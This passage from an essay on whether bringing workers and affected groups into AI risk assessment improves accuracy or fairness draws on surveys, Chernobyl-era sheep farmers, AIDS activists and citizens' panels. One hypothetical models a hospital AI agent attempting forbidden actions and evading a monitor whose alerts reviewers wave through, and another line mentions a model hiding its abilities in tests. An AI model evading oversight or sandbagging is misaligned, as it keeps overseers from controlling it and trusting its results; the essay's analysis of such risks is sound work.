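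Outsiders can supply only some of the missing information. Anyone with access to a chatbot can send it a thousand job applications with different names and compare the replies. But only the developer can say with authority how it obtained its training data and what conditions moderators worked under. The developers Reuel and colleagues interviewed gave these disclosures low priority unless they helped sell the product or met a legal requirement.

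This is better evidence about companies' incentives than about the effects of leaving groups out. A company could hire sociologists who know about moderators' working conditions and still publish nothing about those conditions. A law requiring disclosure might achieve more, but someone would first have to tell legislators that the subject matters.

### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

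Critics of AI safety often argue that warnings about extinction draw attention away from harm that AI is already doing. A 2023 editorial in the journal *Nature* took this view, calling "fearmongering narratives" about existential risks "not constructive" (quoted in *Big bang, low bar*). The argument could be about individuals, who may stop worrying about biased software after reading about human extinction, or about institutions, which have limited money, staff and time.

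In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, the political scientists Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether reading about existential risks makes individuals less concerned about immediate ones. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024, with 3,000 Americans in the first, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in the second, and 4,800 Americans in the third. Participants saw five news headlines with short introductions, about existential risks, immediate risks or the benefits of AI, except for a control group that saw none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*, so that differences in style would not affect the results.

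Participants then rated what AI was capable of causing, how likely various outcomes were, and how large their impact would be. Reading about existential risk raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. It did not reduce their ratings of AI's capability to cause immediate harm, which rose by 0.18 in the first experiment and 0.12 in the third, though the 0.12 increase could be due to chance.

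One result did suggest that reading about existential risk distracts people from immediate harms. In the second experiment, people who had read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. This difference just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance after adjustment for the number of hypotheses tested. In the larger third experiment, the difference was 0.11 points in the opposite direction and not significant. A few alarming headlines probably do not make people care noticeably less about present harms.

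This is fairly good evidence against the simplest form of the claim. But participants rated each harm separately, so they could increase their concern about extinction without reducing their concern about anything else. A parliamentary committee with ten free hours has to take time from one risk to give more to another. Hoes and Gilardi also asked some participants to rank risks, which is closer to a real choice, but in their article they use only the ratings to test for distraction. A single set of headlines is also a weak substitute for years of news coverage.

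Warnings of extinction may also not hold the public's attention for long. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, report that such warnings have not led to sustained public mobilisation, and that concern rises when messages are about jobs, relationships and mental health. They tested messages on 1,063 people, and they work for campaign and policy organisations that want more public engagement. They therefore have an interest in which message works, but no obvious reason to prefer a weak one.

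Most of the evidence about institutions consists of arguments and individual cases. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a research review, cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential policy agendas can make documented social and environmental harms less visible. The review treats the experiments as evidence against distraction in individuals, but leaves open what happens to funding and regulation.

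One version of the argument is that talk of extinction makes AI seem powerful, which attracts hype and investment, and these draw attention away from present harms. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) questions each step. ChatGPT may have caused both the investment and the fear of extinction, so neither need have caused the other. More investment also need not reduce attention to present harms, since these can damage a company's brand and companies often talk about them. But companies can talk about harms without acting on them, and Reuel and colleagues found that developers were reporting less about bias. The 2025 paper does accept that technology executives may distract from present harms when they oppose regulation and promote self-regulation instead.

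Joe Biden's executive order on AI covered civil rights and job disruption as well as biosecurity, as Tech Policy Press notes, so a government can address both kinds of risk in one document. The International AI Safety Report, by contrast, narrowed its agenda in 2026, as described earlier. But if the United Nations panel covers bias and privacy, those subjects have moved to another body rather than disappeared.

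Opponents of regulation have also cited a lack of evidence against both agendas. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a bill aimed at preventing AI from causing mass casualties, and called for policy based on empirical evidence. Casper and colleagues compare this with a remark by Jacob Helberg, a senior adviser at a Stanford University centre, who said there had not been "massive evidence" of discrimination by AI. If legislators act only on harms already measured thoroughly, they may neglect both extinction and subtle discrimination. In that case, people worried about one would lose little by supporting people worried about the other.

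### Remedies for one unfair program

Groups that fear different harms tend to propose different remedies. Suppose an insurance company uses an AI program to rank its staff for promotion, and the program marks down people who have taken parental leave. The table shows what several remedies would do in this case.

| Remedy | Effect on the promotion program | Who can act | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
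| Evaluation | The developer compares scores for similar staff with and without leave | Developer | Nobody may think of testing for leave |
| Technical safeguard | The developer retrains the program to ignore gaps in employment | Developer | The program may infer leave from other data |
| Disclosure rule | The developer must document its tests and let regulators see them | Regulator | A published fault may remain unrepaired |
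| Liability | An employee who missed promotion can sue | Employee and court | The harm has already happened |
| Bargaining right | The union negotiates whether the score counts at all | Union and employer | It covers only workplaces with a union |
| Limit on use | The law forbids promotion decisions based on AI scores | Legislature | It also rules out programs fairer than managers |

Technical researchers mostly work on evaluations and safeguards. More than a third of the safety papers in Silva's collection were about attacking models to find weaknesses or training models to behave well. Unions ask for the right to bargain, while Victor Zhenyi Wang, writing for Tech Policy Press, proposes stronger employment law and strict limits on use, like the European Union's restrictions on facial recognition. With an evaluation or a safeguard, the developer usually decides whether the program is good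 enough. Liability, bargaining and legal limits give at least part of that decision to someone else.

These remedies also suit different risks. Compensation cannot help after human extinction, so people who fear it will want tests and limits before a system is released. A wrongly rejected employee can still go to court, and may benefit more from a legal right than from a safer model next year. A panel made up mainly of people who fear extinction may therefore list remedies that suit that danger but are less useful for others. Outsiders still depend on technical work, because a court or a union needs some way to show that the program treats parents unfairly.

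Technical researchers do not reject the outsiders' remedies, however. In the University College London survey, two-thirds wanted the creators of AI systems to answer for their systems' effects on the world. Only a quarter thought companies should be free to train models on any publicly available text or images. Nearly half wanted companies to get explicit permission from the people who made the material, with little difference between researchers in universities (47%) and industry (43%). Casper and colleagues, who are also technical researchers, propose 15 regulatory goals to help governments find and study AI risks.

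The remedies in a report may depend less on who answers the questionnaire than on which remedies it lists. If AI researchers are asked only about safety research, the results will show support for safety research. If they are also asked about legal responsibility, a majority may support that too, even if no lawyers or union officials are added to the sample.

### Experts who worry about jobs

Panels without labour representatives have still considered harm to workers, which is strong evidence that other groups will also bring up economic harm. Jobs were the fourth most common worry in the University College London survey, and most AI authors in the AI Impacts survey thought worsening inequality deserved substantial or extreme concern. The Delphi panel also took inequality and unemployment seriously.

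The two surveys are weaker evidence that experts consider the same harms as workers. O'Donovan and colleagues defined "impact on jobs" as AI replacing labour or reducing employment opportunities. Two of the 11 AI Impacts scenarios are about near-full automation, and another mentions biased hiring. None is about the experience of working under an AI system, though respondents could add their own scenario. A warehouse worker whose software sets an unsafe pace still has a job, so her complaint would not fit easily into either survey.

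The Delphi panel did better, since its definition included worse jobs as well as lost ones. Good background reading may have been enough to get these harms onto the list. But a heading such as "inequality and unemployment" does little to help legislators choose between retraining, a limit on surveillance and a right to refuse unsafe targets. If leaving groups out makes a difference here, it is more likely to change the details of harms and remedies than the broad headings.

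### What would show that absence is the cause

Most of this evidence compares groups that differ in many ways, so it can't show what would change if the missing people took part. An experiment could show this if machine-learning researchers, union officials and social scientists each wrote a list of risks and remedies, and a survey team gave every respondent one of the lists at random. If respondents from the same population then had different priorities depending on which list they saw, the choice of list would be the cause. The team should first ask respondents to describe their worries in their own words, to find out what they would mention without a list.

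In a 2023 experiment, AI Impacts asked 1,329 researchers how much society should prioritise AI safety research. Half saw four examples of such research, and the other half saw those four and a fifth, about bias in AI. The extra example made no difference to the answers, and 70% of all respondents wanted safety research to have a higher priority. The change was slight, but the result suggests that briefly mentioning a neglected subject is not enough to change researchers' priorities.

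Testimony might have a greater effect. Field randomly assigned passages about AI safety to experts, and a similar experiment could test this with legislative staff. One group would read a technical briefing on content filters, and a second would read the same briefing with a moderator's account of her working day. Because people may write more after reading more, a third group would read the briefing with extra technical material as long as the moderator's account. Everyone would then draft recommendations. Judges who did not know which version each person had read could count the harms and remedies and rate how specific they were.

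Researchers can't test the distraction claim with a randomized experiment, but they could compare legislatures over time. They might count the hours committees spent on discrimination and employment before and after some legislatures opened inquiries into catastrophic AI risk, and compare them with similar legislatures that opened none. ChatGPT arrived everywhere at about the same time, so the comparison would largely remove its effect. If those hours fell only where inquiries opened, that would support the distraction claim. A rise there would suggest that interest in catastrophe had brought more attention to AI issues of every kind.

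## Does including affected groups improve judgement, or only make it fairer?

If an experiment showed that union officials list dangers that machine-learning researchers leave out, someone would still have to decide whether the longer list was better, since some of the extra dangers might not be real. Accuracy and fairness are separate reasons for including the officials and need separate tests.

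The argument from accuracy goes like this:

1. Every group of experts takes some things for granted, and some of these assumptions are false.
2. People seldom notice an assumption that everyone around them shares.
3. Affected groups do not share all of the experts' assumptions and can show that some are false.
4. So experts will judge AI risks more accurately if they hear from affected groups and respond to them.

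### Criticism from different starting points

The philosopher Helen Longino is the best-known defender of the first two premises. Scientists need background assumptions to connect evidence to theory, and she argued in the 1990s that criticism from people with other points of view keeps personal preferences from deciding which assumptions scientists keep. Science for the People's *The Deep Sociality of Science* explains that, on this view, a mixed community is better able to recognise and change its assumptions.

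The Edinburgh Futures Institute's *A shrinking path to safety* gives the example of pulse oximeters, which estimate the oxygen in a patient's blood by shining light through the skin. Their designers failed to make sure that they worked on darker skin, and during the COVID pandemic the devices missed dangerously low oxygen levels. This example supports varied testing more directly than varied teams. A dark-skinned engineer might have thought to check for the problem, but any engineer who tested the device on a varied group of patients might also have found it.

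Longino thought that presence was not enough, and that a community also needs places where people can criticise its work, members who change their views in response, shared standards for judging arguments, and enough equality that no argument counts for less because of who makes it. A panel that includes three care workers but never changes a draft because of them does not become more accurate by including them.

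The philosopher Sandra Harding (not the Harding who co-wrote *What Is AI Safety?*) made a stronger claim, known as standpoint theory. From the 1980s onwards, she argued that research which starts from the lives of people with little power can reveal things that powerful people miss. The reasoning is that subordinates have to understand both the official account of a system and what it really does, while their superiors can get by with the official account. For example, a warehouse worker has to know roughly how the software sets her target, or she may lose her job, and she also knows how working to that target affects her back. Her manager can do his job from the dashboard without knowing either.

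A worker's position plausibly gives them an advantage in judging warehouse targets, but not in judging whether a language model hides its abilities during a test. People in similar positions also disagree, as the American unions do about data centres. Standpoint theorists answer that people gain the insight only by thinking together about their situation. That makes the theory harder to test, because a theorist can always say that a contented worker has not gained the insight yet.

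### What the sheep farmers knew

The third premise, that affected people can correct experts, is a factual claim. A much-cited case comes from the hills of Cumbria in north-west England, where thunderstorms in May 1986 washed radioactive caesium from the Chernobyl accident onto the pastures. Scientists and politicians said the effects would be negligible. But on 20 June the government banned the movement and slaughter of sheep in the affected areas, and said the ban would last three weeks.

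*The co-expertise experience of upland sheep farmers in the UK* (Nisbet, 2026) explains the scientific basis for the three weeks. Lambs excrete caesium quickly, so the level in their meat halves about every 12 days. Officials had found lamb with 1,500 becquerels per kilogram, above the limit of 1,000. On clean grass, a lamb at 1,500 would fall below the limit in about a week and reach roughly 450 in three.

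The scientists had based their model on lowland clay soils, which bind caesium. But caesium stays mobile in the acid peat of the hills, so the grass took it up again and the lambs kept eating it. In July the government extended the ban indefinitely.

In *Misunderstood misunderstanding*, the sociologist Brian Wynne draws on long interviews with farmers who had been right about several practical matters. Scientists fenced sheep into plots spread with different amounts of bentonite, a mineral that binds caesium, to test whether it would protect the sheep. The farmers warned that hill sheep are used to roaming and would lose condition behind fences, which would ruin the experiment. The scientists ignored them, and later quietly abandoned the experiment for that reason. Officials also advised farmers to keep their lambs on the cleaner valley grass, but there is so little of it that, as one farmer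 put it, the valley would "be reduced to a desert in days".

But the farmers did not find the biggest mistake, which was about soil. Some ecologists told Wynne they had known about it and had warned the government, whose advisers thought mainly in terms of physics. If that is true, the government needed to listen to more kinds of scientist, and the farmers' absence had little to do with the failed forecast.

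The farmers' record on the source of the caesium is mixed. Many suspected Sellafield, the nuclear plant on the coast below them, which had been secretive about a fire in 1957. Scientists ruled out the plant using the ratio between two forms of caesium, which is about two to one in fresh Chernobyl fallout and ten to one in Sellafield's older material. They later admitted that only about half of the caesium came from Chernobyl. The rest came from sources including nuclear weapons tests and the 1957 fire. So the farmers were right to doubt the scientists' certainty, though this does not show that Sellafield was the main cause.

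Farmers also accused the scientists of having known all along that the contamination would last, and of being too arrogant to see their own ignorance. Wynne points out that these accusations contradict each other if taken literally. He reads both as the farmers defending their identity as specialists. That may well explain the accusations, but a panel trying to establish what the scientists knew would have to reject at least one.

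Other local people may have less to contribute. *Woolly thinking in the field*, a sceptical Times Higher Education review of research modelled on Wynne's study, summarises the research as finding that people struggled with the science, rarely knew where to get reliable information and distrusted experts.

### How AIDS activists changed drug trials

*The Construction of Lay Expertise* (Epstein, 1995) describes how AIDS activists changed the methods of a whole field. In the mid-1980s they demanded faster approval of experimental drugs and set up "buyers' clubs" to import unproven ones. By the end of the decade they were more concerned with how researchers tested drugs, because faster approval was of little use when there were few drugs to approve. More than 1,000 people protested at the headquarters of the US Food and Drug Administration in 1988, and again at the National Institutes of Health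 in 1990.

The protests made officials pay attention, but the activists still had to learn the science. Mark Harrington, who had studied German art and film, stayed up one night listing the words he needed to understand. The list grew into a 50-page glossary for other activists. The virologist Douglas Richman recalled that Harrington's first lecture to the researchers contained inaccuracies he would have punished a medical student for, but he later considered Harrington an important contributor.

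The activists' most interesting argument was about "clean" data. Researchers wanted patients who were as alike as possible, so they turned away people who were taking other drugs or had taken them before. Terry Sutton, who was afraid of going blind from an eye infection, could not join a trial because he had already tried another treatment for it. The activists knew that these rules led desperate people to lie to get into trials, and some participants to take forbidden drugs secretly.

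Suppose a drug cuts deaths over a year from 20% to 10%. If 30% of the patients given a placebo secretly take the drug, deaths in their group fall to 17%, and the trial shows a benefit of seven percentage points instead of ten. The patients know about the switching, but a statistician can allow for it only if someone tells her.

Alvan Feinstein, a professor of medicine at Yale, had already distinguished in 1983 between "fastidious" trials and "pragmatic" ones, which accept the untidiness of ordinary medical practice. The activists favoured pragmatic trials, found allies among biostatisticians, and won looser entry rules, more varied participants and permission to take other medicines during a trial. *AIDS and Objectivity*, in Issues in Science and Technology, says the conflicts over the drug AZT fundamentally transformed how the Food and Drug Administration works.

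Some leading activists later moved back towards supporting strict trials. Hopes of a quick cure had faded, doctors were arguing about what the existing drugs achieved, and the activists wanted hard data. Their point about secret drug-taking was still sound, but they had changed their minds about part of the remedy. Epstein documents changes in procedure but does not measure whether the new trials gave more accurate answers. The case is good evidence that patients can know something researchers need, but weaker evidence that their demands improved the results.

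### Who doubts a technology most?

In *The Certainty Trough*, MacKenzie (1998) describes how doubt about a technology varies with people's distance from it, a pattern he drew partly from research on nuclear missile guidance. People who build a system know its weaknesses and have some doubts. People who use or manage it without having built it have fewer. Outsiders who dislike the technology or support a rival have the most. The trough in the title is the low point for committed users on a graph of uncertainty against distance.

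For AI, this is a reason to ask engineers as well as the executives who buy their products, but it is a much weaker reason to include affected groups. A worker who resents her scheduling software would appear among the distant doubters on the graph, which does not show whether she doubts the software because she knows its faults or because she dislikes it.

The anthropologist Myanna Lahsen observed and interviewed climate modellers and the atmospheric scientists they worked with, and found the pattern too simple. The modellers were sometimes worse than users at spotting their models' shortcomings. These users were scientists, so her finding supports listening to well-informed users, such as a nurse who compares a program's advice with the patient in front of her. The nurse is far from the training data but very close to the errors, so a single scale from near to far can't describe her position.

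The trough also cannot show whose estimate of the risk of catastrophe is right, because it describes confidence that a technology works. An engineer who watches a model fail every day may conclude that it is too weak to escape human control, or that it is too unreliable to be given control of anything.

### A theorem about diversity

Some defenders of inclusion rely on mathematics. In 2004 Lu Hong and Scott Page published a theorem which they summarised as "diversity trumps ability". It describes a group looking for the best item in a finite list of solutions. Each member has a method that either improves on the current solution or leaves it alone. Members work in turn, each starting where the last one stopped, until nobody can improve the result. The theorem needs these conditions:

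- All members rank the solutions in the same way and can recognise an improvement.
- Nobody finds the best solution from every starting point.
- Wherever the search gets stuck short of the best solution, someone in the population can improve on it.
- One type of member does better alone than any other type.
- The groups are large enough, and the pool from which they come is much larger.

Under these conditions, a group picked at random will beat a group made up of the best individual performers.

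In a small example, four solutions, A to D, are worth 1, 2, 3 and 4 points. Ana's method turns A or B into C, where she gets stuck. Ben's turns A into B, where he gets stuck, and C into D. If all four starting points are equally likely, Ana averages 3.25 points alone and Ben 3.0. Picking the two best individual performers from a large pool of Anas and Bens gives two Anas, who still average 3.25 because they get stuck in the same place. Ana and Ben together always reach D and score 4. Pairs picked at random are mixed half the time and average about 3.56 overall.

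In 2014 the mathematician Abigail Thompson showed that the theorem needs a further condition, which in effect rules out ties between solutions, and argued that the repaired version is trivial. With a large enough pool, the "best" group consists of copies of one person, while the random group includes someone who can improve on any solution where others get stuck, so the conclusion follows almost directly from the assumptions. Thompson also thought Hong and Page's computer simulation showed the benefits of random search rather than of diversity.

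The philosopher Daniel Singer has defended the diversity reading against her. But he and colleagues, led by Patrick Grim, also found that the result depends on how random the problem is. If problems have more structure, so that skill at one carries over to the next, a group of the best performers can do better than a diverse group.

The theorem fits some AI work better than other work. People trying to break a model's safeguards can usually tell when an attack has succeeded, so a chemist may be able to carry on from the point where a programmer got stuck. A panel estimating the chance of extinction cannot check which of two answers is better, so it fails the first condition. The theorem is also about methods of solving problems, so it gives no reason to expect a benefit from a panel whose members have different jobs but reason in the same way.

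### A say for everyone affected

The argument from fairness makes no claim about accuracy:

1. People have a right to a say in decisions that seriously affect their interests.
2. Decisions about which AI risks to accept seriously affect workers and others who now have no part in them.
3. So these people have a right to a say in those decisions.

Political theorists call the first premise the all-affected principle, and as stated it is too broad. In 1974 the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a woman with four suitors. Her choice matters a great deal to all of them, but nobody thinks they should vote on whom she marries. A more defensible version would cover only decisions that impose burdens or risks on other people. It would still apply to an employer who puts staff under automated scheduling and to a government that allows the release of a dangerous model.

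It can be hard to say who is affected. Robert Goodin, another philosopher, pointed out in 2007 that the answer depends on the options, and the options depend on who is deciding. If a supermarket's managers are choosing between two scheduling programs, the decision seems to affect only the staff. If someone suggests spending the money on extra cashiers instead, the decision also affects unemployed people in the neighbourhood.

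The supermarket could still draw up a reasonable list, mainly of its staff and the families who depend on their wages. For extinction, the list includes everyone, so a Kenyan data labeller, an American machine-learning researcher and a Peruvian farmer have equal claims to a say. The labeller has a special claim when the subject is her own working conditions. For extinction, the principle supports elections or panels chosen by lot rather than reserved seats for labellers or unions.

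Future people are even harder to include. Some theorists would give people a say in proportion to what they have at stake, and by that rule future people might outvote everyone alive. Somebody would have to speak for them, and they could never dismiss a spokesperson who got their wishes wrong. A campaigner could demand a halt to AI in their name, as could a developer who wants faster progress towards new medicines. Which people will exist also depends partly on what we decide, so there is no fixed group to represent. A panel can consider future people by counting harm to them in its estimates, but that does not give them a say.

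### Noise and shared mistakes

Some questions are so technical that most people's answers would be little better than guesses. Collins and Evans, in *The Third Wave of Science Studies*, therefore separate expertise from political rights, an approach that sometimes calls for more public involvement in technical decisions and sometimes for less. They re-examine the Cumbrian case to show the distinction. Scientists who wanted a better experiment should have invited a shepherd from an uncontaminated valley, who understood how fenced sheep behave despite having lost nothing. A shopkeeper in a restricted valley suffered when the farmers had no money, but knew nothing about the sheep's behaviour.

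Adding laypeople's guesses to specialists' estimates can make the average less accurate. Suppose 20 specialists estimate a percentage, with independent errors that are typically about 10 points. Their average will typically be wrong by 2.2 points. If 80 laypeople with independent errors of about 30 points join them, and every answer counts equally, the typical error rises to 2.7 points.

That loss is small compared with the error a shared mistake can cause. If a false assumption makes every specialist's answer 8 points too high, their average will typically be wrong by 8.3 points. Adding the 80 laypeople cuts this to 3.2 points if they don't share the assumption, but leaves it above 8 if they do.

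So a group's typical error matters less than whether its errors differ from those of other groups. Sometimes they do not, as when experts, superforecasters and the public probably all expected too little progress on software tasks in 2026. Unfamiliarity with a field also does not show that someone's answer is wrong, and in Field's survey it explained little of the disagreement about catastrophic risk.

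Researchers also do not need to average every group's answers to every question. The scientists in Cumbria could have taken the farmers' advice about fences without asking them to estimate how caesium moves through peat.

### Blurred priorities and political attack

New participants bring new subjects, and some people in AI safety fear that these will crowd out the worst dangers. Albergotti suggests, by comparison, that the US agency responsible for physical safety at work would do everything worse if it also had to prevent discrimination, retrain workers who had lost their jobs and cut carbon emissions. Someone who attended a meeting of White House advisers on AI in 2024 told him that conservatives might come to see all AI safety as "woke AI", and that work on less divisive problems such as bioweapons could suffer. Alondra Nelson replied that some of the wider issues, including fraud against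 older people and the surveillance of workers, had support in both parties.

The comparison is a good argument for separate agencies, but not for leaving people out. The United States has another agency for discrimination at work, and workers can complain to it. Governments could likewise set up one panel on loss of control and another on AI at work, with different members. The political warning has some merit, but a narrow remit offers little protection. Britain began with a narrower idea of AI safety than the United States, yet in 2025 both governments removed the word "safety" from the names of their institutes.

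The dispute continued in 2026 among people who want to slow AI down. In Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, the commentator Anton Leicht worries that a popular movement would take up everybody's complaints and drop the issue of extinction, and that it could damage the credibility of the field's experts. Alex McCoy of the campaign group Humans First answers that Congress will legislate on AI anyway, and that organised groups will shape the result. John Sherman, who runs the AI Risk Network, cares most about extinction but thinks campaigners must take "side roads" through jobs, children and data centres.

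Transformer mentions a poll that ranked existential risk last among the public's worries about AI. Supporters and opponents of broad coalitions can both cite it, since a broad coalition might easily abandon a cause so few of its members care about, but campaigners who stay out of coalitions will have few voters behind them. That dispute is about how to win votes, and a research team can ask nurses how often they override a program without building a political movement.

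### False balance and vested interests

Giving critics a place can also make a settled question look open. Demeritt (2006) describes conservative think tanks and industry-funded groups that spent millions spreading the claim that global warming was a hoax. Lahsen (2005), in *Technocracy, Democracy, and U.S. Climate Politics*, concludes that opening science to more people is unlikely to succeed in the United States while access to money and the media is so unequal and so few people can judge scientific claims. An open panel on AI could similarly fill with people whom companies pay to attend.

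Including both sides creates false balance only if the evidence clearly favours one of them. The AI Impacts survey showed that AI researchers are divided about extinction risk, so a panel drawn entirely from one side would mislead people more than a mixed one. But if repeated tests have shown that a model can break into a certain kind of network, a panel does not need a member who denies it. Longino's conditions apply to critics too, so a critic who never responds to evidence has no better claim to a seat than an expert who ignores criticism.

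Representatives also have their own interests. A union official might exaggerate job losses to attract members. The AIDS activists Epstein studied were often more radical than the gay community they spoke for, and most of the leading ones were white, middle-class, well-educated men. One of them later recalled representing activists, never people with AIDS.

Company researchers have interests too, and may own shares that would lose value if a regulator delayed their employer's next model. Excluding unions for having interests while admitting company staff would be inconsistent. But adding a second interested group doesn't necessarily correct the first group's bias, because their interests may coincide. Construction unions and AI companies, for example, both gain from new data centres.

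Organisers can make members declare their interests, and give more weight to checkable claims. They can also notice when people speak against their own interests. The Cumbrian farmers stood to lose if customers learned of older contamination from Sellafield, so they probably suspected the plant sincerely, but this doesn't make it likely that they were right.

### Which parts of a judgement need which knowledge

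A hospital might want an AI agent to maintain its computer systems and AI scheduling software to set its nurses' shifts. It would need to judge how likely the agent is to evade oversight and how much harm the schedules would do. The table divides each judgement into parts and shows who knows most about each part.

| Part of the judgement | Agent evading oversight | Automated scheduling |
|---|---|---|
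| What counts as harm | Patients, doctors and technicians | Nurses and their families |
| Whether it can happen | Machine-learning and security researchers | Software engineers and nurses |
| How often it happens | Researchers who run tests; staff who review alerts | Nurses, payroll staff and social scientists |
| Whether a safeguard works | Security researchers and reviewing staff | Nurses, managers and labour lawyers |
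| How much to accept | Patients, staff and the public | Nurses, the employer and patients |

The agent performs a million actions a year. Researchers estimate that one in 10,000 is an attempt at something forbidden, or 100 a year. A monitoring program flags 90 of these attempts and misses 10. If the technicians who review the flagged actions stop 95% of them, four or five get through, and with the 10 the program missed, the total is about 15 a year. But the technicians might tell the panel that they have hundreds of alerts to clear each shift and approve most of them without looking closely. If they stop only 60%, then 36 get through and the total is 46.

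Including what the technicians know would triple the estimate. But they know nothing about how often the agent attempts forbidden actions or how many of those attempts the monitor misses. If the researchers' figure for attempts is ten times too low, the total is too, and the technicians' knowledge would not correct it.

For the schedules, the nurses' knowledge matters more. The hospital's records may show that each nurse averages 30 hours a week, but a nurse who alternates between 15 and 45 hours may be unable to arrange childcare or predict her pay. She would tell the panel to look at changes from week to week, and at late shifts followed by early ones. She can't tell from her own experience whether the software or a staff shortage is to blame, but a social scientist could find out by comparing wards that adopted the software at different times. A machine-learning researcher can explain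 what the program is optimising but has little else to add.

### Estimating a risk and accepting it

Whether the hospital should use the agent depends on what the agent's 46 forbidden actions a year could do, what the agent saves, and how much danger patients and staff are willing to accept in return.

The end of the sheep restrictions shows the difference between estimating a risk and accepting it. In 1997 independent scientists talked with farmers and other groups about alternatives to testing live sheep, including feeding the animals a compound that reduces how much caesium they absorb. The groups rejected many of the alternatives, some because they would spoil the landscape or upland lamb's natural image. The testing continued, and according to Nisbet, the discussions of the first 20 years overwhelmingly favoured keeping it.

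The old limit applied to the caesium in a kilogram of meat, but new international guidance then led the Food Standards Agency to assess how much radiation people would receive from eating the meat if the agency lifted all the controls. The more highly exposed consumers would receive at most 0.21 millisieverts a year, compared with a reference level of 1.

Physicists and monitoring teams could calculate the 0.21. Setting the reference level at 1 was a decision about how much risk is acceptable, and comparing the two numbers did not settle what to do. At a workshop in 2010, farmers, unions and the meat trade discussed what else mattered, such as customers' confidence, the price of sheep and how the agency would announce the change. After a public consultation that drew 15 responses, the restrictions ended in June 2012. The farmers' involvement made the decision better informed and probably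 fairer. But only a new method of assessment showed that the controls had become excessive, although farmers had long been asking how much longer they would last.

The two tasks cannot be fully separated, because scientists have to decide how much evidence is enough. If the hospital's agent evades oversight in none of 300 independent tests, researchers can be 95% confident that it would do so in fewer than about 1% of such situations, assuming it behaves the same way outside the tests. Lowering that limit to 0.1% would take about 3,000 such tests. To choose between 300 and 3,000, researchers must weigh the harm of delay against the danger to patients, which they cannot do with statistics alone. The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that all scientists make such choices when they accept a hypothesis. Patients therefore have a claim to be consulted about the standard before testing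 begins, even if they don't know how to run the tests.

Whether people can accept a risk for themselves also matters. Epstein describes how AIDS activists turned a debate about protecting patients from dangerous experiments into one about their right to take the risk. Someone who volunteers for an unproven drug bears most of the danger herself, and a nurse might choose unpredictable shifts for higher pay. But a patient on a ventilator cannot opt out of the AI agent that maintains the hospital's computers, and nobody can accept the risk of human extinction for herself alone. People who share a risk they cannot escape need some way to decide about it together. Giving each of them a veto would not work, because one person could then block a system that might save thousands of others.

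## Which methods bring excluded groups in, and what have they produced?

People without a veto can still influence a decision if they help choose the questions, write the rules, or make those in charge explain a refusal. Researchers, governments and AI companies have tried several ways to give people this kind of influence. Some of these attempts changed an AI model or came shortly before a new law, while others ended in a report that nobody had to answer.

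### Reserved places

One method is to decide in advance how many places each group gets. None of the seven expert surveys compared earlier reserved any for workers. The James Lind Alliance has done something similar in British medicine since 2004, helping patients, carers and clinicians choose which questions about a disease researchers should study next. Organisers first run an open survey asking all three groups what they want to know about treatment. They then discard questions that existing research has answered, shorten the list with a second survey, and hold a workshop where the three groups together rank the ten most important.

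In 2015, Sally Crowe and colleagues compared the results of 14 of these exercises with registered trials for the same conditions. Drugs made up 18% of the treatments on the priority lists, 37% of those in non-commercial trials and 86% of those in commercial ones. Existing research was therefore a poor guide to the priorities of patients and clinicians. The comparison does not show how much of the difference came from the patients, because clinicians chose the priorities with them.

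### A wider definition of "expert"

Noortje Marres, a sociologist at the University of Warwick, and her colleagues consulted a broad group of experts. People counted as experts if they had experience of an issue and were willing to debate it seriously. In autumn 2021 the team asked people in Britain who worked on AI and society to name the most important AI controversies of the past ten years, including any that others had overlooked.

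Shaping AI's *Shifting AI controversies* (2023) reports that respondents mentioned facial recognition most often. They also objected to how companies build AI, such as by taking data without consent and exploiting workers, and were already worried about large language models a year before ChatGPT. Extinction is not among the main problems the team describes. This is no more surprising than the high estimates of extinction risk at the Summit on Existential Security, since the team had invited specialists in AI and society.

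In March 2023, about 35 of the people consulted met in London. *The Shape-Shifter*, by Gobbo, Marres and colleagues, lists participants from organisations including Amnesty, the government's Office for AI, the drug company AstraZeneca and the Serpentine Galleries. They worked in groups of five to seven, and each group rated one controversy on five scales, including how serious the harm was, how far the public had taken part and how many people held power. Each person cut a strip of cardboard to the length of their rating, wrote a reason on it and stacked it on a nail. The group then agreed on one thicker strip for each scale and used plasticine to model the debate they would prefer.

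The workshop's cardboard strips let participants show where they disagreed before anyone had to compromise. Some participants refused to choose a single position, and one group bent its strip into a horseshoe to show that a problem was both local and global. All the groups thought a few actors held power. Participants also concluded that Britain lacks the infrastructure for public participation in AI debates, which leaves those debates to the technology industry, professional experts and activists. Most of the people at the workshop belonged to those same groups. The officials who attended had no duty to act on the workshop's conclusions or use its method.

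The team later extended the consultation to France, Germany and Canada. Poletti, Marres and colleagues (2026) found in *A tale of two controversies* that disputes about a particular system in a particular place tend to involve organised communities with a clear stake in it. Disputes about generative AI as a whole cover many subjects in little depth and involve the general public. A researcher who asks about "AI" will therefore struggle to identify the affected group, while one who asks about face scanners in schools can start with the pupils, parents and teachers.

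### Panels of residents

A citizens' assembly brings together residents chosen by lot to hear evidence, deliberate and make recommendations. The People's Panel on AI was a small version of this. The campaign group Connected by Data brought 11 members of the public to the AI Fringe, a series of talks held alongside the 2023 Bletchley summit. The members questioned speakers, discussed what they had heard and recommended, among other things, a global body for governing AI that would include citizens. The government had not commissioned the panel and did not have to reply.

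Through three public events in Salford and Stockport, starting in July 2022, Manchester Metropolitan University recruited nine people for a panel intended mainly for marginalised communities. After two days of training in data, AI and ethics, the panel held four sessions in which it questioned businesses and researchers about a product or idea they had presented. A developer can learn more from this than from a general debate, because the panel can ask what happens when a particular program makes a mistake. But nine people who came to a public event about AI are not a representative sample of Greater Manchester.

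Panels can also advise researchers. In Connected by Data's *Public Voices in AI*, a facilitator who ran two such panels writes that both led to "tangible improvements" in the research programmes they advised. This is the facilitator's own judgement, which readers could check if the programmes published their plans from before and after the advice.

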